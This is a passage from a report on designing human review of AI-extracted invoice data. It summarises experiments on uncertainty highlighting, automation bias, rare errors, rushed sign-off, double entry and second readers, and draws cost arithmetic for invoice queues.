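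| The whole document | A blurred scan or a new supplier's layout | The reviewer has no starting point |

The extracted value is the natural default unit to mark. Zhang and colleagues argue for scoring written text in units between a word and a whole answer, because a single word's score rarely means anything and one score for a whole answer can't show where the error is. An invoice field is already a unit of that size.

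A designer can still use the other levels where they fit. If the sum of the line items differs from the subtotal by exactly 10.00, the system can box the three amounts and underline their tens digits. If the number of extracted rows doesn't match the number on the page, it can outline the whole table.

### Colour, numbers, words and order

Colour is quick to see but doesn't explain the doubt, and some reviewers can't tell red from green. At AWS's suggested threshold of 0.8, the wrong due date, which scored 0.97, gets a green box that a reviewer can easily take as confirmation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, suggest green for words a model is very sure of, because red marks alone lowered people's opinion of the advice. On an invoice, it seems safer to leave high-scoring values unmarked, since a high score can reflect only clear print.

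Reviewers may not know what to do with a number, even though it looks more informative than a colour. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed programmers several ways of displaying doubt about machine-written code. The programmers strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities. They also disliked a single score for the whole piece of code, and one said that 80 and 90 percent didn't feel very different. For a due date, the difference between a score of 0.97 and 0.99 determines whether a review is worth its cost, but the software has already made that decision by the time the reviewer sees the invoice.

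The order of the fields can guide attention without colour. If the due date comes first in the list, the reviewer sees it first. But the fields then no longer match their order on the page, so the reviewer has to jump around the scan.

### Two screens for the same invoice

Suppose the software gets two fields wrong on the example invoice, reading the first line item as 1,260.00 and returning 14 September as the due date. Two versions of the screen flag the same fields, one with scores (invented for this example) and the other with reasons.

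| Field | Screen with scores | Screen with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Line items: 1,260.00, 1,800.00, 1,150.00 | Red boxes, 0.62 each | "Line items add up to 4,210.00. Subtotal on the page: 4,200.00." |
| Due date: 14 September | Red box, 0.97 | "The page has another date: 14 October." |
| Total: 5,040.00 | No mark | No mark |

With the scores, the reviewer compares three amounts with the page and will probably find the misread digit. The error in the due date is harder to catch, because the reviewer finds 14 September in clear print on the page, sees that the software was 97% sure and accepts it.

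With the reasons, the reviewer knows to look for a difference of 10.00. The note about the date leads to a different check, because the reviewer has to read the labels on two dates to choose between them.

A reason can also send the reviewer to the wrong place. If the software misread the subtotal but flags the line items, the reviewer may change a correct line item. The message should therefore show both the subtotal and the sum of the line items, without marking either as wrong. A reviewer may also stop checking once the two figures match, even though the descriptions could still be off by a row. The software can only give reasons that someone has programmed. For a supplier's name, it may only be able to show two different readings side by side.

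None of the experiments in this section compares these two screens. The case for showing reasons rests partly on Kim and colleagues' finding that people rejected wrong answers more often when they saw a contradiction. A failed sum would be a contradiction of this kind. Programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study also asked for reasons, and one complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete something, add something or change the whole line. Their requests don't show that reasons help people find errors.

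### What marks did for professional translators

The most thorough test of marks comes from translation, where editors correct machine output much as reviewers correct extracted values. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) worked with 42 professional translators. Six made the edits behind one set of marks, 24 corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, and 12 judged the results. The editors in both languages worked through the same 51 documents, about 6,800 words of social media posts and biomedical abstracts.

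The researchers compared four versions of the screen, with three editors per version in each language:

- no marks
- human-made marks, on text that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
- automatic marks from a model trained on errors that people had labelled
- uncertainty-based marks, on words where the translation model's probabilities varied most over ten slightly altered runs

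All three kinds of marks had two strengths, for minor and major doubts. A mark disappeared as soon as the editor changed the word. The researchers first measured each editor's speed, then spread fast and slow editors evenly across the four versions.

No kind of mark made editors systematically faster. Differences between editors mattered more, and those who were fast beforehand stayed fast. The kind of text also made a difference. On the biomedical texts, two thirds of the editors who had used marks were slower with them than in their own later work without them, by a factor of up to two. On social media posts, the same proportion were up to three times faster with marks. Sarti and colleagues suggest that marks in the biomedical texts led to slow checks of technical terms, while those in the posts mostly pointed to style issues that editors could fix quickly. An invoice probably needs both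 quick and slow checks. Comparing a digit with the page takes seconds, but finding out which payment terms apply can take much longer.

The marks did point to places that needed work. Editors were two to almost five times as likely to change marked text as unmarked text. Still, in both languages and both kinds of text, more than half of the editing fell outside the automatic and uncertainty-based marks.

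To see whether marks only drew attention to problems or also provoked changes, the researchers compared editors who saw the marks with editors who worked on the same text without them. Italian editors changed 37% of the text under human-made marks when they could see the marks and 18% when they couldn't. Dutch editors changed 26% with the marks and 28% without, so the marks made almost no difference to how much of that text they changed.

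### Thirteen planted errors

Overall quality ratings differed little between the four versions, because editors brought most passages close to the maximum score with or without marks. For a finer test, the researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as a removed negation, a wrong acronym or two swapped numbers. Each result below covers these errors and six editors.

| Marks on the screen | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected |
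|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Human-made | 65% | 63% |
| Automatic | 62% | 60% |
| Uncertainty-based | 100% | 60% |

Editors with marks corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of these errors, which is the best evidence in this section that marks can improve a review. Human-made marks did little better than the other two kinds. Marks make errors easier to notice, but editors still left 40% of the planted errors in the text when uncertainty-based marks covered all of them (last row).

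The results for single errors are rough, but two of the errors resemble ones found on invoices. Editors corrected one wrong number 67% of the time without marks and 83% of the time with each kind of mark. They corrected a pair of swapped numbers 17% of the time without marks and 33% to 67% of the time with them. Marks didn't help with the removed negation, which 50% of editors restored without marks and 33% to 50% restored with them.

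Most editors said the marks neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". The measurements contradict this view, at least for the planted errors. An organisation that only asks its reviewers whether marks help could therefore make the wrong decision about whether to keep them.

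### Doubtful words in a machine's answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared marks of different sizes. Each of the 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. They saw an AI system's answer to each question, and four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Before deciding, they could follow the links in the AI's answer or search the web.

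One group of 48 saw only the answers. The second saw a red bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The fourth saw the answer with doubtful words shaded in red.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Participants' final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 48.3% | 65.7% |
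| One score | 76.6% | 44.9% | 61.7% |
| Score per reasoning step | 82.0% | 48.1% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 42.7% | 64.8% |

Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI on 73.0% of the questions, compared with 67.4% for those who were shown no uncertainty information. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so their accuracy didn't improve. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The whole-answer score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers without improving those answers.

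Participants who saw the diagram searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group shown no uncertainty. They also clicked fewer links, 31.8% against 55.7%, but the 31.8% is doubtful because it doesn't fit the paper's separate figures of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check and felt less need for an outside one.

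Lonkar's evidence packet could have the same effect, because it also puts a score and a passed check in front of the reviewer.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the marks' size from the effect of the scores' quality, because the shading used token probabilities while the other two displays used scores that the model stated itself. The researchers deliberately did not correct the overconfidence in any of these scores, and better scores might have led to a different result.

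Bo and colleagues found the opposite reaction to shaded words. Their 400 participants answered two reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right or wrong at random. One group saw it with uncertain words in red or pink, and another saw it with a fixed sentence reminding them to verify it.

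Among participants whose first answer to a law question differed from the advice, the share who resisted wrong advice rose from 44% without marks to 62% with them. But the share who took up right advice fell from 66% to 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. The marks seem to have made people more sceptical in general without helping them tell good advice from bad. On these figures, marks would improve decisions only if less than about 56% of the advice were right.

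Participants also spent more time on marked advice and rated it lower for accuracy and helpfulness. The fixed reminder did better on the law questions, where 56% resisted wrong advice and 71% took up right advice. This was the only significant improvement in the balance between the two. On the bean estimates, no version clearly improved that balance. A reminder is easy to add to an invoice screen, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing it over time. A reviewer who opens 100 invoices a day might stop noticing it within a week.

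It is unclear why shaded words increased agreement in one experiment and scepticism in the other. Bo and colleagues' participants had already committed to their own answer, and the marks may have given them a reason to stick with it. An invoice reviewer usually sees the extracted value before reading the page, which is closer to the medical experiment.

### Likely mistakes or improbable words

Both of these experiments shaded words by token probability, although there was already reason to doubt that signal. In the earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 30 programmers at a large technology company each corrected three short programs written by an AI model. One program had no marks, one had marks on tokens the model had given a low probability, and one had marks on tokens that programmers were likely to change. To find the likely changes, the researchers first asked other programmers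 to fix the same code and marked whatever at least four out of six had edited. Both kinds of marks covered about the same amount of text.

| Marks | Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38.3% |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30.0% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 minutes | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on low-probability tokens. It is less certain that they were faster with marks on likely edits than with no marks, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Marks on low-probability tokens brought no benefit on any measure.

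A model can give a low probability to a correct value because other values would also do. In code, this happens with the name of a new variable, and on an invoice, it happens with an item description that the model could have abbreviated in several ways. The screen should therefore mark the values that are likely to be wrong rather than every value with a low probability. A record of past corrections can help to identify likely errors.

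The researchers knew what people would change in these particular programs because others had already fixed them. No invoice system has that advantage. A system that learns from past corrections has to generalise to new invoices, and it will miss the kinds of errors that reviewers have always missed.

### Do people neglect what isn't marked?

The main hazard of marking doubtful values is that reviewers assume the unmarked ones have been checked. Suppose the example invoice goes to a reviewer because an item description is smudged. The due date is also wrong but has no mark, so the reviewer fixes the description and approves the rest. Without any marks, the same reviewer might have read every field.

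Sarti and colleagues' data allow a fairly direct test of whether visible marks affect how people edit unmarked text. The table first shows the share of unmarked text that editors changed when they could see marks elsewhere, then the share of the same text that other editors changed on a screen without marks.

| Marks on the screen | Dutch, biomedical | Dutch, social media | Italian, biomedical | Italian, social media |
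|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 5% / 8% | 7% / 15% | 5% / 2% | 13% / 4% |
| Uncertainty-based | 7% / 8% | 11% / 17% | 8% / 2% | 14% / 7% |
| Automatic | 6% / 9% | 8% / 17% | 11% / 2% | 18% / 6% |

The Dutch results are consistent with the hazard. Editors who saw marks changed less of the unmarked text in every comparison, and about half as much in some. They changed almost as much of the marked text as the group without marks did, so the difference wasn't just a general tendency to edit less. In the Italian results, editors who saw marks changed more of the unmarked text in every comparison. Marks seem to have made these editors change more of both the marked and unmarked text.

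Each figure comes from only three editors, so personal habits could explain much of this. Also, not every change corrects an error, and the Dutch editors may have skipped some needless rewording.

The planted errors are a better measure but a much smaller sample. In four cases, a set of marks left an error unmarked in both languages. Editors corrected one of these errors, an inserted piece of text, 100% of the time when the screen had no marks but 50% of the time when it had marks elsewhere. For the other three, all wrong acronyms, the correction rate rose from 0% to 58%, from 0% to 25% and from 17% to 33%. In two of those three cases, a second wrong acronym in the same passage had a mark in one of the languages, which may have helped.

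The programming study shows no sign that marking likely edits made programmers neglect the unmarked code. Unmarked tokens survived unchanged 87.1% of the time when the screen marked likely edits, compared with 79.3% for all tokens when it marked nothing. The second figure is lower because it includes the tokens that most needed editing. Without those, it is also about 87%.

One of the three programs had a single mark, on a superfluous zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass all the tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers who saw the mark submitted this incomplete fix, compared with two of the eleven who saw no marks. Those three also submitted it sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 7.5 for the other two. Overreliance on marks would produce this pattern, but there are far too few programmers to conclude that it did.

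Participants may have agreed more with shaded answers because they took the unshaded words as reliable, which would be another sign of the hazard. Some translators said they reacted the opposite way, ignoring the marks and checking every sentence after they noticed that the marks had missed errors. Reviewers may not do this until they see the marks miss an error, which could take a long time on invoices, where most unmarked values are right.

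The evidence doesn't settle whether marking doubtful values makes reviewers neglect the unmarked ones, but an example shows how much neglect would outweigh the benefit. Suppose the reviewers' screens contain 100 wrong values, 60 of them marked, and reviewers would catch half of all errors without marks. If marks raise the catch rate for marked errors to 70%, reviewers find 12 more of them. They find fewer errors overall only if their catch rate for the 40 unmarked errors drops below 20%. If only 30 of the 100 errors are marked, the gain is 6, and a drop from 50% to 41% on the other 70 is enough to cancel it. Marks are therefore much safer when the confidence scores flag most of the errors.

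### How far this carries over to invoices

Unlike the people in these experiments, an invoice reviewer can usually find the correct value on the page. Participants with a medical question had to judge sources they found online, and those with a law question had only their own reasoning. General trust or scepticism should matter less when the reviewer can check the page, so the results on agreement and doubt are a weak guide to misread digits. They are more relevant to the rule error, where the reviewer has to decide whether the tax belongs in the cost.

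Translation editing is closer in form to invoice review, since editors also compare two texts side by side, but many of their changes are a matter of taste. In that study, the planted errors are the closest match to errors in an invoice. Programmers could run their code and see it fail, whereas an invoice reviewer gets comparable feedback only from a sum check or a comparison with the payment terms.

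Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite a study of handwriting recognition by Lank and colleagues, which is closer to document work. People in that study could miss recognition errors, and highlighting the errors slowed people down and lowered the error rate. However, the study highlighted actual errors, while a real system has to guess where the errors are. Gosmar and Zenezini's screen, used on real invoices, highlights fields with low scores, but their published results don't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the review itself.

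False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem on invoices than in the medical experiment, where half of the AI's answers were wrong. In the hypothetical month, only 100 of the 1,000 flagged values were wrong, so nine out of ten marks would be on correct values. The cost rule makes this worse for important fields, because it sends a due date to review even when the chance of an error is only 2%. Reviewers who find 49 marked values correct may not look closely at the fiftieth. The experiments were too short to show how quickly this happens. The translators did their main task within two weeks, the programmers spent about an hour, and the online participants took between 10 and 24 minutes.

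A screen could use different signals for values that are probably wrong and values that are merely expensive to get wrong, instead of putting a red box around both. If a check has failed or two readings differ, something is probably wrong, and the value deserves a conspicuous mark with the reason. If the due date is flagged only because an error would be expensive, it could appear without a warning mark in a short list of fields to confirm on every invoice. The reviewer would then look at a wrong due date even when its confidence score is high and nothing contradicts it. The study of translators and the law-question study both used marks in two strengths, but neither tested whether the second strength helped.

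### Which choices to make now and which to test

Shading text by raw token probability shouldn't be the default, because it brought no benefit in code and didn't improve accuracy in the medical experiment. Marks should be few and based on the estimated chance of an error. Buyers shouldn't expect them to save time, since the translation study found no consistent gain.

Other choices are based more on reasoning about the invoice than on experiments. These include marking whole values, showing both figures when a sum doesn't match, leaving high-scoring fields without a green box, and keeping a fixed list of important fields. They take little effort and are easy to reverse.

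It is still unclear whether reviewers catch more errors when the screen shows reasons for doubt than when it shows scores, and whether moving doubtful fields to the top works better than colouring them. The most important open question is how many unmarked errors reviewers miss because other values are marked. An organisation can measure this by planting errors in unmarked fields and showing the same invoices to some reviewers with marks and to others without.

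## Organising the work so that reviewers catch errors

Thresholds and marks can draw a reviewer's attention to a wrong value, but the buyer still pays the wrong amount if the reviewer accepts it. Reviewers do this fairly often, even when they can see the correct value. How often depends on the kind of error and on how the organisation sets up the work.

For invoices, the best-supported remedy is to have reviewers type the most important fields from the page before they see the extracted values, then have software compare the two. This takes longer than checking the extracted values, so it suits the total and the due date better than item descriptions. A second reader can also help, but much less than multiplying the two readers' miss rates would imply if both start from the same extracted value.

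### What people missed with the table in front of them

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that is unusually close to invoice review. They had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, scope 2 the electricity it buys, and scope 3 other emissions along its supply chain.)

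The researchers wrote the figures themselves, without AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong, and they modelled the errors on those language models had made with similar tables. Every worker saw ten tables. The first three figures were all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

| Kind of error | Share caught | Closest error on the example invoice |
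|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | 82% | 1,260.00 for 1,250.00 |
| Right number from the wrong cell | About 77% | Delivery date returned as due date |
| Number that breaks a reporting rule | 31% | Tax booked as part of the cost |

Nearly one worker in five accepted a misread digit even though the table was on the same screen as the figure. Showing the source page next to the value lets reviewers compare the two, but some won't do it, or won't do it carefully.

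The rule errors are more worrying. More than two thirds of the answers were wrong, even though workers had gone through a tutorial and the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The same difficulty also led to false corrections. BlackBerry's figure was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it, because recognising this required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. A reviewer who doesn't understand how the buyer treats tax could likewise approve wrong invoice bookings and change right ones.

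The catch rate for a wrong due date depends on the invoice. If the page has 14 October next to the words "Due date", the error resembles a number from the wrong cell, and 77% is the closer figure. If the page says only "30 days after delivery", the reviewer has to apply a rule to get the date, and 31% may be more realistic. The experiment didn't test anything like the lost table row, because every question was about a figure that someone had already supplied.

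### Typed corrections, bonuses and first impressions

Half of the workers had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Beck and colleagues stress in their abstract that the extra work reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong figures. Workers who had to type corrections did miss more errors, but they also made fewer false corrections, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a regression that also accounted for the workers' age, attitudes and time on the task, accuracy didn't differ between the two groups.

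On real invoices, the trade-off could favour typed corrections more strongly. In the hypothetical month, reviewers see 100 wrong values and 900 correct ones, so lowering the false correction rate by one percentage point prevents nine correct values from being changed, while a one-point fall in the catch rate lets one more error through. Reviewers may also make fewer careless rejections if they have to find the correct value on the page before rejecting the extracted one.

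That argument works for a date or an amount, which takes a few seconds to type. Restoring a lost row means entering a description, a quantity, a unit price and an amount, so a tired reviewer has an incentive to overlook the gap. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first group rejected. For most invoice fields this would waste time, because a second person has to open the page. Splitting the work makes more sense for long tables. An easier option is to let the reviewer click on the right number in the page image instead of typing it.

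Half of the workers could also earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. A bonus can't help someone who doesn't know the rule, and this one may also have been too small or too hard to win. Or the workers may already have been doing their best.

Workers who started with three wrong figures were also no better at finding later errors than those who started with three right ones. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three correct figures may be too few to create that kind of trust, whereas an invoice reviewer might see several hundred correct values before the first wrong one.

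Workers' attitudes mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view missed more errors than sceptics did. Sceptics made more false corrections but were still more accurate overall. Recruiting sceptics on this basis would be a mistake, though, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious reviewers. When nine values in ten are right, a sceptic's extra false corrections could outweigh the extra errors caught. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, and more than half of the workers had not taken the survey.

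The high error rate and the participants' lack of training in emissions reporting limit the other results too. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many missed errors were due to the suggestion and how many to the difficulty of the table.

### Do professionals catch more?

Training and experience help, but a study of radiologists suggests that they don't protect people from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In the study, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

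| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. An organisation that measures its reviewers only by overall accuracy could therefore miss a large difference between them.

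This result is more relevant to the tax booking than to a misread digit, because a mammogram has no printed answer to compare with the suggestion. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. If that holds for documents, automation bias should be stronger when the reviewer has to look up a contract than when the page is already open at the right place.

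Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when a reviewer accepts 14 September while the label "Delivery date" is in view. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a reviewer overlooks the missing row with 1,800.00.

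*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. The reduction is encouraging, but a clinician who edits a note has usually just had the conversation it describes. An invoice reviewer has no memory of the delivery and relies entirely on the page and the purchase order.

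Careful review can also use up the time the software was supposed to save. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. This finding doesn't show how many errors physicians catch, but if a draft needs that much editing, the physician must either lose time or let mistakes through.

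### Evidence from systematic reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews extract data from published studies into tables, which is close to what an invoice system does. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by a version of Claude and checked by a person. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six ongoing reviews.

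The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate (91.0% compared with 89.0%) and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions, occurred in 2.5% of items with AI and 2.7% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a set of slides by the lead author, Gartlehner (2025), breaks the errors down by type.

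| Type of error | AI extraction checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Missed data accounted for about 60% of the errors in both columns, which is another reason to compare the number of extracted rows with the number on the page. Fabricated data was the only error type more common with AI, and in these cases the person checking had accepted a value that the paper didn't support.

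This study is the best evidence in this section that trained people can check AI extractions under real conditions without a loss of accuracy. However, the judges went back to the publications only when the two methods gave different results, which happened for 22.8% of the items. They would have missed any error that both methods made, so the true error rates could be higher. The study also compares complete workflows and doesn't report what share of the AI's errors the human checkers caught. Time savings varied, and in the review of nerve blocks the AI-assisted method took longer, with a median of 85 minutes per study compared with 60.

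*Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial comparing AI-assisted extraction with extraction by two people, which could provide a stricter test.

### When errors become rare

Better extraction makes each remaining error harder for a reviewer to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and learn to expect that nothing is there.

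The effect may be weaker when a reviewer checks one value against a crop of the page, because this involves less searching. It should be stronger when a reviewer scans a whole invoice for a missing row. In *Another potential AI problem* (American Banker), Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored employees who overlook the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

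For example, suppose reviewers check 1,000 values in an invoice queue. A better model reduces the number of wrong values from 100 to 10, but the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 50%. In both cases, reviewers wrongly change 1% of the right values.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values in the queue | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 5 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 5 |
| False corrections | 9 | 10 |
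| Errors left after review | 29 | 15 |

The buyer ends up with fewer errors than before, but the new model's queue started with only 10, so the review added 5. The old review process is now harmful, and a manager wouldn't notice any change in the reviewers' behaviour because they still confirm most values and correct a few.

It makes sense to review only the values most likely to be wrong, which also keeps errors frequent enough for reviewers to expect them. Fields where an error could cause a very large loss, such as the bank account, are an exception and still need to be compared with the supplier's record. Planting errors on purpose also makes wrong values less rare, but a reviewer who learns to recognise the planted ones may pay no more attention to the rest.

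### Sign-off in 1.2 seconds

Compulsory sign-off only works if the person who signs has looked at the case. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged treatments that the insurer's list didn't pair with the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive treatments and doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after the treatment. Patients sued the company over the practice that year.

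Whatever the merits of the claims, nobody can open a file and compare it with a rule in 1.2 seconds. At that pace, a reviewer would review the 1,000 values in the hypothetical month in 20 minutes. Gosmar and Zenezini report 45 seconds for a whole flagged invoice, and at that pace 1,000 reviews would take 12.5 hours. The workers in the emissions experiment averaged 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables.

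A manager can use times like these to detect when someone signed off without reviewing, but not to confirm that a review was careful. In the emissions experiment, workers spent 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones, and a simple comparison showed almost no relation between time and accuracy. In the regression, slower workers caught somewhat more errors but also made more false corrections.

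The same arithmetic limits how many documents a person can review. If a careful check of an invoice takes 45 seconds, a person working without a pause can do at most 80 an hour, so a reviewer with a target of 200 would have to skip careful checks. Beck and colleagues cite experimental work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more strongly to an AI system's suggestion when they had less time to decide. This doesn't establish how many invoices a day are too many, but an organisation could find its own limit by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

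A minimum time per invoice is easy to enforce but easy to get around, because a reviewer can read something else while waiting for the button to become active. Removing the option to approve many documents with one click is probably more useful. If a reviewer skips a section, as AWS's package allows, the system should treat that section as unreviewed and hold any payment above the sign-off limit.

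### Entering the value before seeing the machine's

In all the arrangements so far, the reviewer sees the extracted value and then decides whether to reject it. The software can instead hide that value. For example, the screen shows the invoice and an empty field labelled "Due date", and the reviewer types 14 October. The software compares this with the extracted 14 September and reports a mismatch. The reviewer then looks at both dates on the page and chooses one.

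The basic method, known in data-entry research as double entry, is to type the data twice and have software find the differences. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets each, using double entry, visual checking or single entry without a check. Visual checking resulted in about 30 times as many errors as double entry and wasn't significantly better than no check. Because of these errors, two thirds of the visual-checking group got a wrong value for a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability.

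*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) compared visual checking with double entry, in which data is typed twice, and with reading the data aloud. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data as the other methods. Reading aloud also worked well, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from typing alone. Both double entry and reading aloud make it harder to pass over a number after only a glance.

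These effects are much larger than any found in the experiments on marks. Double entry works because the person doesn't have to notice an error, since the software detects every difference between the two readings of the page. Errors remain only where both readings are wrong in the same way.

The students in the experiments were copying data from sheets, so the results apply well to misread digits but less well to selection errors, where someone picks the wrong value from the document. If the reviewer also mistakes the delivery date for the due date, both entries will match and the check will miss the error. Typing the total won't reveal a wrong tax booking either, unless the reviewer also has to enter the cost of the goods.

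The main objection is cost, because typing every field would bring back most of the work that the software was meant to remove. Suppose an ordinary check costs 0.50 and catches 80% of errors, while typing the value first costs 0.80 and catches 95%. The extra 0.30 is worth paying when

probability of an error × 0.15 × loss > 0.30

This holds for the total, with a loss of 200, when the chance of an error is above 1%, and for the due date, with a loss of 40, when it is above 5%. Both fields qualify in a queue where one value in ten is wrong. An item description with a loss of 2 never qualifies.

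A reviewer who has just typed a value may defend it when the software reports a mismatch. The screen should therefore show both values and where each appears on the page, without identifying which one came from the software.

### Two readers and the shared suggestion

Suppose the queue contains 100 wrong values and each reviewer misses 20% of them. The first reviewer lets 20 through. If the second misses 20% of those 20, only 4 errors remain, or 4% of the original 100. This calculation is correct only if the two reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an error because the first one did. In general:

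share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

A shared suggestion makes the last term larger. Suppose 10 of the 100 wrong values look so plausible that every reviewer who sees them first accepts them, as might happen with a clearly printed 14 September. Each reviewer also independently misses 10 of the other 90. Each still misses 20 errors, but both now miss the 10 plausible ones and about 1 of the others, so about 11 errors get past both reviewers instead of 4.

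This affects whether the second reader is worth the money. Checking all 1,000 values again costs 500. If the two readers' errors are independent, the second reader finds 16 more errors at a cost of about 31 each, which is less than the loss of 40 from a wrong due date. With the shared suggestion, the second reader finds only 9, at about 56 each, and the buyer would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

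Even without a shared suggestion, people tend to miss the same errors because some kinds are harder to catch than others. At the catch rates from the emissions experiment, an average reader would miss about 33% of errors if misread digits, values from the wrong year, values from the wrong scope and rule errors were equally common. If every error were equally hard to catch, two independent readers would both miss 11%. Because the rates differ, both would miss about 3% of the misread digits and 48% of the rule errors, or 15% of errors overall. More than three quarters of the errors that both readers miss would be rule errors, and adding a second reader with the same training is a poor way to catch those.

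For the same reason, agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. Beck and colleagues note that errors tend to be more systematic when people work from machine suggestions than when they work on their own, and that measures of agreement can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

Evidence from systematic reviews suggests that two people extracting data independently make fewer errors than one person checking another's work, though the difference may be modest. In several earlier studies collected in Gartlehner's slides, error rates were 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person checked the first one's work, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted the data independently. The last two ranges meet at 16%, and because they come from different studies, the difference between them may partly reflect different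 material.

Errors remain even when two people extract the same data independently. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 100 participants extracted data from ten trials of drugs and ten of other treatments. The conclusion is in the title of the 2024 preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*.

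An AI tool could also serve as the second reader. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit and ChatGPT as replacements for one of two human extractors. On 30 articles, 92% of the values Elicit extracted were correct, and it found 92% of those it should have found. The corresponding figures for ChatGPT were 91% and 89%. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) support the same arrangement in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*.

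In both studies, the AI replaces a person who would have read the document separately. If a buyer already uses one model to extract values and adds a second to check them, there is still no person reading the document, and the two models may share the same weaknesses. If a person types the due date without seeing the model's answer, the buyer gets two fairly independent readings with only one human review.

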